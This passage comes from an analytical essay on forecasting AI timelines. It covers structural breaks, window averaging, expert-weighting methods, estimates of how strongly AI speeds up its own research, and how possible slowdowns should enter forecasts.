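For this example it is 0.74, falling to 0.50 after five new observations and 0.32 after twenty. The right-hand side is also the standard error of the estimated break, the typical amount by which noise alone would make the old and new averages differ. A break is worth acting on once it is larger than one standard error, but the usual statistical test doesn't confirm a break until the estimate reaches about two, so a forecaster should respond to breaks between those sizes even though the test can't confirm them.

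METR's data are a fairly clear case for using only recent observations. The time horizon METR measures has grown by about 1.9 doublings a year since 2019 and by 4.1 a year since 2024, a difference of 2.2. If we treat 2019–2023 as five old observations and 2024–2025 as two new ones, the threshold is 0.84*s*. Using only the recent data is better unless yearly growth normally varies by more than 2.7 doublings, which would be more than the average growth itself. On METR's old task suite, the difference is 1.5 doublings and the limit falls to 1.8, which still seems like too much variation for a series that an exponential fits well. However, people chose 2024 as the dividing line after seeing the data, which probably exaggerates the break.

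Whether to keep the old data matters more at longer lead times. As in Farmer and Lafond's formula, the squared error of a forecast *τ* periods ahead is roughly *τs*² plus *τ*² times the squared error in the estimated average. With a break of 1, the squared error for the next period is 1.87 using all 22 observations and 1.50 using only the new data. Ten periods ahead, the squared errors are 97 and 60. With a break of 0.5, the ten-period squared errors are 35 and 60, so discarding the old data gives the larger error.

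A forecaster can give the old data partial weight. If *d* is 1, the best mixture gives the old average about a third of the weight and has a squared error of 0.34, which is lower than the error from using all of the old data or none of it. If *d* is 0.5, the best mixture gives the old average nearly two-thirds of the weight and has a squared error of 0.19. But the best weights depend on *d*, and the forecaster has only two new observations to estimate it from.

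### Discounting and averaging

Two common methods avoid estimating the break. Exponential discounting weights each observation at a fixed fraction of the one after it. Window averaging makes several forecasts from different amounts of recent data and takes their mean. *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) analyses window averaging in detail. The table shows both methods applied to the same example, with 20 old observations and two new ones. The discounting column uses a fraction of 70%, and the averaging column combines windows of 2, 12 and 22 observations. Lower values are better.

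| Size of break | All data | New data only | Discounting | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 3.35 | 0.50 | 1.14 | 1.46 |

Averaging is never terrible and is sometimes the best of the four methods. It is worse than using all the data when there is no break, and much worse than using only the new data when the break is very large.

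The results of discounting depend heavily on the chosen fraction. At 70%, a forecaster has the equivalent of about six observations, even if the series goes back a century. Pesaran and Pick show that the error from having so few never disappears as more data arrive. In their examples with 100 observations, a fraction of 95% did better than averaging for large breaks and worse for small ones, while 99% did the reverse.

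They also compared averaging with detecting the last break and using only the data after it. In simulations where the break came 5, 10 or 20 observations before the end, averaging did better when the break was at most three-quarters of the noise's standard deviation, and detection did better when it was a full standard deviation. In their review *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, Giacomini and Rossi (2014) conclude that detecting a break and then modelling it does not forecast well in practice. The estimated date may be wrong, and even with the right date there may be too few observations to estimate what changed.

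Results on real data are less impressive. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures, with data up to November 2008. The typical error from averaging was 3% smaller than from using only data after the last detected break, and the improvement was significant for eight indexes. The error was 0.2% smaller than from using all past data, and that improvement was not significant for any index.

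A larger comparison, the Bank of England paper *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2010), tested several methods on 94 British economic series and 97 American ones. Window averaging did best on the British series. In 1992–1999 its typical error there was 8% lower than that from using all the data, and in 2000–2008 it was 10% lower. On the American series, its typical error was 3% higher in 1975–1986, when it did significantly worse for 12 series and significantly better for none, but 5% lower in 1998–2008. The difference between the countries probably has to do with how often the series changed, since a standard test found breaks in 33 of the British series but only six of the American ones.

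The same study tried a more cautious strategy, monitoring. The forecaster checks for a break every period and, after an alarm, gradually moves weight from the old model to one fitted only to later data. This rarely made forecasts much better or much worse. One difficulty is that ordinary break tests assume there is no break in the last 5–15% of the data, where a forecaster most wants to look for one.

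Heavy discounting produced the most extreme results. It was usually the best method in simulations of a simple average that kept shifting, and it cut the typical error by more than 80% when the shifts were large and frequent. On the real series, it was the worst method on average in both countries, and its error for one American series was almost 16 times that of using all the data. Eklund and colleagues suggest averaging as a useful default but do not recommend a single method for every case.

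For AI timelines, this supports averaging a forecast based on the trend since 2019 with one based on the trend since 2024. Few people have good grounds for being sure which trend is right.

### When the best forecaster changes

Forecasters can lose their advantage just as models can. Giacomini and Rossi's review compares the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts with a survey of professional forecasters. The Federal Reserve was more accurate for most of the 1970s and 1980s, but the survey caught up in the 1990s and 2000s and at times did better. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2019) adds that the professionals underestimated the 2007–2009 recession by more than the Federal Reserve did, while the Federal Reserve overestimated the recovery by more.

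An average over the whole record can hide a change like this. Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.10 for eight years and 0.30 for the next two, while another scores 0.20 throughout. Their ten-year averages are 0.14 and 0.20, so the first looks clearly better despite doing worse in the last two years. Rossi therefore recommends measuring accuracy directly over recent stretches instead of testing whether a model's parameters have changed, because accuracy and parameters can each change without the other. But two years of forecasts give a noisier estimate than ten, so choosing how far back to look involves the same trade-off as before.

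Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, developed a way to follow such changes automatically. An "expert" here is anything that makes forecasts, whether a person, a group or a formula. One simple version works like this:

1. Give each expert a starting weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Forecast the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to it, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
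4. Take a fixed share of the total weight, such as 10%, from all the experts in proportion to their weights, and divide it equally among them.
5. Repeat from step 2 for the next question.

Without step 4, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, which works well when the same expert is always best. An expert who forecasts badly for a long time loses almost all weight and needs a long run of good forecasts to recover. Sharing keeps any expert's weight from getting too small.

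Suppose two experts start with weights of 99% and 1%, and then conditions change so that the second expert gives twice as much probability as the first to every outcome. The second expert's weight then grows as follows:

| Questions since the change | Ordinary updating | With 10% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 7% |
| 2 | 4% | 16% |
| 3 | 7% | 30% |
| 4 | 14% | 47% |
| 5 | 24% | 63% |
| 6 | 39% | 74% |
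| 7 | 56% | 82% |

The second expert takes the lead after seven questions with ordinary updating and after five with sharing. The gap is much larger if the old favourite has a longer record. If the odds start at a million to one in its favour, ordinary updating takes 20 questions, but sharing still takes only five.

The drawback of the sharing method is that it never gives one expert all the weight. If the first expert stays twice as good as the second forever, the second expert's weight falls toward zero under ordinary updating but stays at about 9% under the sharing method.

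Suppose a reader favored the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament over the AI specialists by 99 to 1, based on the superforecasters' record on world politics, and then updated on the tournament's four AI results in turn. The specialists had given those results 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Ordinary updating would raise the specialists' weight from 1% to 40%. Splitting 10% of the total weight equally between the two groups after each update would raise it to 70%. Both figures are too high because the four results weren't independent.

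### What the guarantee promises

Herbster and Warmuth compare their method with someone who knows in hindsight which expert to follow in each period and exactly when to switch. They prove a limit on how much worse their method can do. The extra loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of switches, but only logarithmically with the number of experts and the typical time between switches. They assume nothing about why or how often the best expert changes.

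The limit is easy to calculate for the version above. Call the number of experts *N*, the number of questions *Q*, the number of switches *k* and the share *a*. Multiply together the probabilities that the method gave to everything that happened. The result is at least as large as the same product for the ideal sequence of experts, times

(1/*N*) × (*a*/*N*)^*k* × (1 − *a* + *a*/*N*)^(*Q* − 1 − *k*)

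Updating with sharing is equivalent to giving every possible sequence of experts a prior probability, and this expression is the prior probability of the ideal sequence. It is the product of the probabilities of starting with the right expert, making each switch at the right moment, and keeping the same expert the rest of the time.

For two experts, one switch, a 10% share and 20 questions, the expression is about 1/101. The method therefore gives each outcome at least 79% as much probability as the ideal sequence does, on a geometric average. If the ideal sequence gave every outcome 70%, the method would be guaranteed to average only about 56%, barely better than a coin toss. With 200 questions and a 1% share, the guaranteed ratio rises to 97%, and the average to about 68%. These figures are worst cases, and the method will often do better, but the guarantee is useful only over a long series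 of questions.

The best share depends on how often the leading expert changes, which nobody knows in advance. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* describes a way to tune the share automatically. This adds the same loss as estimating a coin's bias from its tosses, which is small over hundreds of questions but harder to ignore over twenty.

A good score from this method doesn't show when the best expert changed. Herbster and Warmuth say their algorithms predict nearly as well as the best division into periods would have, but do not find that division. A rising weight also doesn't show whether an expert understands AI better or just has an outlook that suits the current period.

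### Why these methods struggle with AI timelines

These methods were designed for economic series, which have far more observations than AI does. METR's new suite began with estimates for 14 models, while Giacomini and Rossi's test needs around 100 observations on each side of the dividing date to work well. Measuring more often would help only if it added new information, and ten models released in the same month mostly reflect the same state of the technology.

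Slow feedback is a problem for weighting forecasters too. A delay of five questions is short for a weather forecaster, who gets an answer every day, but it lasts five years if useful AI questions resolve once a year. An expert who was best for only three years might never receive the most weight before conditions changed again. A larger share would shift the weights faster but also make the method react more to luck.

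The economic methods mostly deal with breaks that have already happened. Pesaran and Pick forecast one period ahead and assume that no break comes before the outcome. That assumption is reasonable for next week's share prices, but much less so for AI in 2036. If a break has a 20% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is only 11%. Even a perfect estimate of today's growth rate would probably be out of date long before the forecast resolved, so a forecaster needs another way to allow for future breaks, such as giving probabilities to separate scenarios.

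A weighted average also cannot fall outside the range of the forecasts it combines. On the 2022 tournament's question about the mathematics olympiad, no weighting of the superforecasters and the specialists could have put the probability above the specialists' 8.6%, even if the weights had been chosen after the result was known. Adding a third forecaster who said 30% would have raised that limit, but only if someone had included them before the result.

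## Forecasting a change with no precedent

Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind AI progress. If AI takes over enough of that research to change the pace, forecasters could face a shift unlike any they have a track record of predicting. They can still work out what it would take for AI progress to speed itself up, and check how close AI companies are to meeting those conditions.

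### When progress speeds itself up

AI can help with its own development without setting off an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study a stricter condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if staff numbers and computing power stop growing. Suppose researchers find a way to get the same results with 1% less computing power. The better algorithm produces a more capable model, the model helps with research, and the research improves the algorithm again. The strength of this loop is the product of three responses, each measured as a percentage gain per 1% gain in the thing before it:

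loop strength = (ability from algorithms) × (research effort from ability) × (algorithms from research effort)

If the strength is 0.5, the initial 1% leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. Algorithms then improve twice as fast as they would without the loop, but the rate levels off. In general, a loop of strength *s* below 1 multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − *s*). If the strength is 1.1, the 1% leads to 1.1%, then 1.21%, and each round is larger than the last. Growth therefore keeps accelerating only while the strength is above 1.

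Harder problems weaken the loop because the same research effort yields a smaller improvement. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more researchers. A shortage of chips also weakens the loop, since a model with better ideas still needs computing power to test them. A shortage of good data can limit the gains in ability from better algorithms. In a July note for METR (2026) about the research, two of the co-authors review these limits and don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

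The loop can also be strong for a while and then fade. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power spent on training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing power needed for that process to almost nothing, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, because so far agents have mostly found the low-hanging fruit of AI research. A forecaster who extended the curve from the middle of a growth spurt would greatly overestimate later progress.

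Even a lasting acceleration might be limited to work that is easy to check, such as improving algorithms, because AI already advances fastest there. Progress on less clearly defined work could stay slow.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They assume algorithmic efficiency improves in proportion to research effort, because both have grown roughly threefold a year. One more point on the index takes about 15% more effective compute, so the loop reaches a strength of 1 if each extra point makes research about 15% more productive.

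Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% a point, which implies a loop strength of about 0.56. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, and engineering is only part of research, so the true average strength may be lower. But Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to have helped more than earlier ones, so the loop may now be stronger than its average.

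In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength at 0.1–0.2. This estimate and the estimate of 0.56 are both below 1, the strength at which the loop would sustain itself, but they lead to very different forecasts. Naam's loop would make algorithms improve only 11–25% faster than they would without it, while a loop of 0.56 would make them improve 2.3 times as fast. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

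A paper published the same month, "What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?", urged governments to prepare for a much stronger loop. Its more than 20 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Srugim's Hebrew-language news report *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'*. They argue that a single organisation could run a digital workforce equal to millions of top researchers.

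The effect of so many researchers depends on how far labour can replace experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other, a thousand times as much labour with the same chips would speed up discovery about 32-fold, the square root of a thousand. If every idea needs its own large experiment, most of the extra researchers would spend their time waiting for chips.

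### Newer evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that in its August 2026 risk report the company didn't believe its models had met this threshold. By early November, its share-sale filing warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the company has already met it.

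The main public evidence in that assessment is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The 1.4 figure deserves considerable weight in forecasts of the whole field.

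METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Cotra estimates that labour would have to become about ten times as productive to double the pace of progress. Ability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If each normally supplies half the growth and compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to be nine times as productive. Cotra allows a range of four to nine, then adjusts upward because faster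 progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Her figure is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the match only weakly supports either number. If labour accounted for two-thirds of research progress instead of half, a threefold improvement would need only 5.2 times the labour. The staff figure also comes from informal polls, and Cunningham and colleagues already thought the earlier fourfold figure was very likely too high.

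Even a true doubling wouldn't show that the loop's strength had passed 1. With a strength of 0.56, algorithms would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast. If algorithms supplied half of the original growth, overall progress would be about 1.65 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI. METR's finding therefore fits a loop that will settle near the present pace about as well as one that will keep accelerating.

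*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar distinction using a different model. Progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates. Self-amplification can also arise between two companies when neither has it alone. Suppose a 1% gain at either company leads to another 0.6% at the same company and 0.5% at its rival, which copies the improvement. A company on its own would follow a 1% gain with only 0.6% in the next round, but if both companies start with a 1% gain, each then gains 1.1%.

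Productivity per index point is a better test than the overall pace. The doubling in self-reported productivity would meet the 15% threshold if Anthropic's newer model were no more than about 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. At twice Epoch's usual rate, a 4.5-point gain takes about two months. If the polls were taken a few months apart, the loop would be close to 1, perhaps slightly below it, assuming the self-reports are accurate and ignoring the need for experiments. Accounting for experiments would put it well below 1.

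METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further gains, but Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's finding.

### The industrial revolution and the choice of trend

A good record of forecasting AI so far may be weak evidence of accuracy about an unprecedented change. When Collier interviewed him about his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo complained that people dismiss unfamiliar forecasts as extraordinary claims. He said that economists who had done that two hundred years ago would have believed none of what has happened since. Collier answered that at almost any moment in history it was correct to predict that you would not live through an industrial revolution. The more a forecast departs from precedent, the more sceptical she is.

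Both arguments are sound, as a simple example shows. Imagine a hundred centuries, one of which contains an industrial revolution. Someone who predicts no revolution every century is right 99 times. But suppose a warning sign appears in the century of the revolution and in four others. The same prediction is right in only 80% of the centuries with the sign, which is when people have most reason to ask whether a revolution is coming.

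Forecasters need to know whether AI that helps with AI research is a sign of this kind, and how often such a sign would be a false alarm. They can't estimate that rate from history, because nobody has seen AI do this before.

Kokotajlo also asked, "Which line are you extrapolating?" Growth of more than 10% a year looks absurd if you extend the world economy's recent growth, but less so if you extend the growth rate, which is much higher now than it once was. He adds that rabbits and grass can reproduce in weeks, so it is physically possible for an economy to grow that fast. This is good evidence that very fast growth is possible, but poor evidence that it is near. Much of the rise in the growth rate also comes from the industrial revolution, so it provides few separate examples of growth speeding up.

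Collier, who calls herself a sensible moderate by instinct, conceded that the wildly bullish have a better record on AI than people like her. Their record is a reason to distrust forecasts of a sudden slowdown, but a weaker reason to expect an explosion, because the successes she had in mind came while people were still doing most of the research.

Bullish forecasts have failed too. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* reports that in 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman machine intelligence within thirty years. (Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* gives his range as 2005 to 2030, in which case the prediction could still come true.) Vinge called the event a singularity because people would have to discard their old models of the world. If he was right about that, forecasters' accuracy before the event is hardly any guide to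 their accuracy after it.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can still disagree when they see the same new measurements. This may make it hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

### Why the timelines are decades apart

Current forecasts differ so much partly because forecasters rely on different trends. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports one of the bolder forecasts, Jack Clark's estimate that an AI model will probably train its own successor by the end of 2028. The forecasts below cover different milestones.

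| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI fully trains its successor | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | — |
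| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, June 2026 | AGI | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, June 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Definitions explain only some of the gap between 2028 and 2050. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is similar to doing all white-collar work. Its question also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which could add a delay.

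The different conditions attached to the two forecasts matter more. The institute's panel gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and its median of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. The AI Futures Project's probabilities assume that neither companies nor governments slow down. Its forecast is also five months newer and accounts for METR's report on Anthropic, which the panel had not seen.

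A large disagreement remains, probably about how much AI will speed up its own development. In a 2025 pilot study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experts gave 20%. Suppose that getting from automated AI research to automated office work would take 20 years at today's pace. Someone who expects no acceleration would add 20 years to their date for automated AI research, while someone who expects AI to make progress 20 times faster would add one year.

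### A forecast mixed over regimes

A forecaster who can't tell which regime is coming can give each one a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the best AI system has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and the question is whether it will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, within 18 months. That would take log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings.

| Regime | Time to reach 167 hours | Probability |
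|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 13.5 months | 50% |
| Doubling every seven months | 24 months | 30% |
| First doubling takes four months, each later one 10% less | 12 months | 20% |

The horizon reaches the target by month 18 under both the four-month trend and the accelerating one, so the chance of reaching it by then is 50% + 20%, or 70%. Averaging the three dates would be a mistake, because the weighted average is about 16 months, and the horizon doesn't reach the target at that point under any of the three regimes.

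A more precise estimate of the four-month trend would hardly change the forecast. Whether its true doubling time is 3.5 or 4.5 months, the horizon reaches 167 hours before month 18, and the forecast stays at 70%. But moving 20 percentage points of probability from the four-month trend to the seven-month trend lowers the forecast to 50%.

The result is less stark if each date is uncertain. With a standard deviation of four months around every date, the chance by month 18 is 64%. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to 4.5 lowers it to 59%, while the same 20-point shift lowers it to 49%. Refining a trend matters more when the deadline is close to the date the trend implies. In the simple version, the chance is 20% at month 13 and 70% at month 14.

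New measurements should change the probabilities. After six months, the horizon would be about 45 hours in the four-month regime, 29 in the seven-month regime and 47 in the accelerating one. If a test gives 45 hours, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction, Bayesian updating moves the probabilities to 58%, 19% and 23%, respectively, and the chance by month 18 rises from 70% to 81%. The measurement makes the seven-month regime less likely but barely helps distinguish the four-month regime from the accelerating one. METR's earlier task suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so it couldn't have supported even this limited update.

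The three regimes also have to cover everything that might happen, but in all of them AI reaches the target by month 24, which leaves out the possibility of a stall. Giving a stall a 10% chance and shrinking the other probabilities in proportion would lower the 70% to 63%.

### Pauses and forecasts that ignore them

Governments and companies can also cause a break by slowing AI down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Local resistance can slow AI too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback.

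A pause has the opposite effect of a jump. If developers stopped for eight months and then resumed at the old rate, every later milestone would come eight months late. In the example, the four-month regime would then reach 167 hours after 21.5 months and the accelerating one after 20, both past the 18-month deadline. A 25% chance of such a pause lowers the overall chance of meeting the deadline from 70% to about 53%.

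A limit on the pace of progress is closer to a structural break. Srugim reports that the intelligence-explosion paper proposes limits on how much advanced systems may improve in a given period. If regulators kept the doubling time at six months or more, reaching 167 hours would take at least 20 months. The delay would grow with each doubling, unlike the delay from a pause.

Many forecasters leave all this out and predict what would happen without a slowdown. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made this an explicit condition of its forecasts, after its members had been making different assumptions. The condition separates a technical question from a political one, which is useful to someone deciding whether a slowdown is necessary. But someone planning for what will actually happen has to combine the two:

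*P*(milestone) = *P*(milestone if no slowdown) × *P*(no slowdown) + *P*(milestone if slowdown) × *P*(slowdown)

The middle of the AI Futures Project's range for AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 is 50%. If that is the chance without a slowdown, a slowdown is 30% likely, and a slowdown would certainly prevent the milestone, the overall chance is 35%.

This assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly, but fast progress is what would alarm people into slowing it. Imagine 100 possible futures, 50 of which would reach the milestone before 2028 at full speed. Governments slow AI down in 30 of those 50 and in none of the others. Of the 70 futures without a slowdown, only 20, or 29%, then reach the milestone before 2028. A forecaster who said 50% was right about what would happen at full speed, but will look overconfident if graded only on the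 futures without a slowdown.

A slowdown also makes the forecast impossible to grade. If companies pause in early 2027 and the milestone doesn't arrive, the forecaster can reasonably say that the forecast's condition wasn't met. Forecasters should therefore specify in advance what counts as a substantial slowdown. A two-week pause at one company probably shouldn't count, while a year-long international limit on training runs clearly should.

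### Signs that would change the probabilities

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd writes that the clearest sign of acceleration would be an upward curve in benchmark results. A steeper line for every developer, including their internal models, would favour the faster regimes more than a steeper line for Anthropic alone. Todd also suggests watching the price of computing power, which should rise if better algorithms make chips more valuable faster than factories can produce them. Revenue is harder to interpret. It seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth could slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

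Other signs bear directly on the loop:

- More research productivity per point of ability. The 15% threshold is uncertain, but a figure that kept rising on randomised trials, instead of staff surveys, would be strong evidence.
- AI making better research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.
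- Shorter development cycles. Anthropic finished training runs for three internal models between July and October 2026. Shorter gaps between models of similar size would let each improvement feed into the next one sooner.
- More spending on AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests the agents are useful, although companies can also overspend on a new tool.

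A slower regime would become more likely if each step forward needed much more computing power than the last, or if AI kept improving at mathematics and code but not at research judgement. Cancelled data centres would also make it more likely, but they would help test whether the loop had passed 1. The best evidence that it had would be progress that kept accelerating after the growth of staff and computing power had levelled off.
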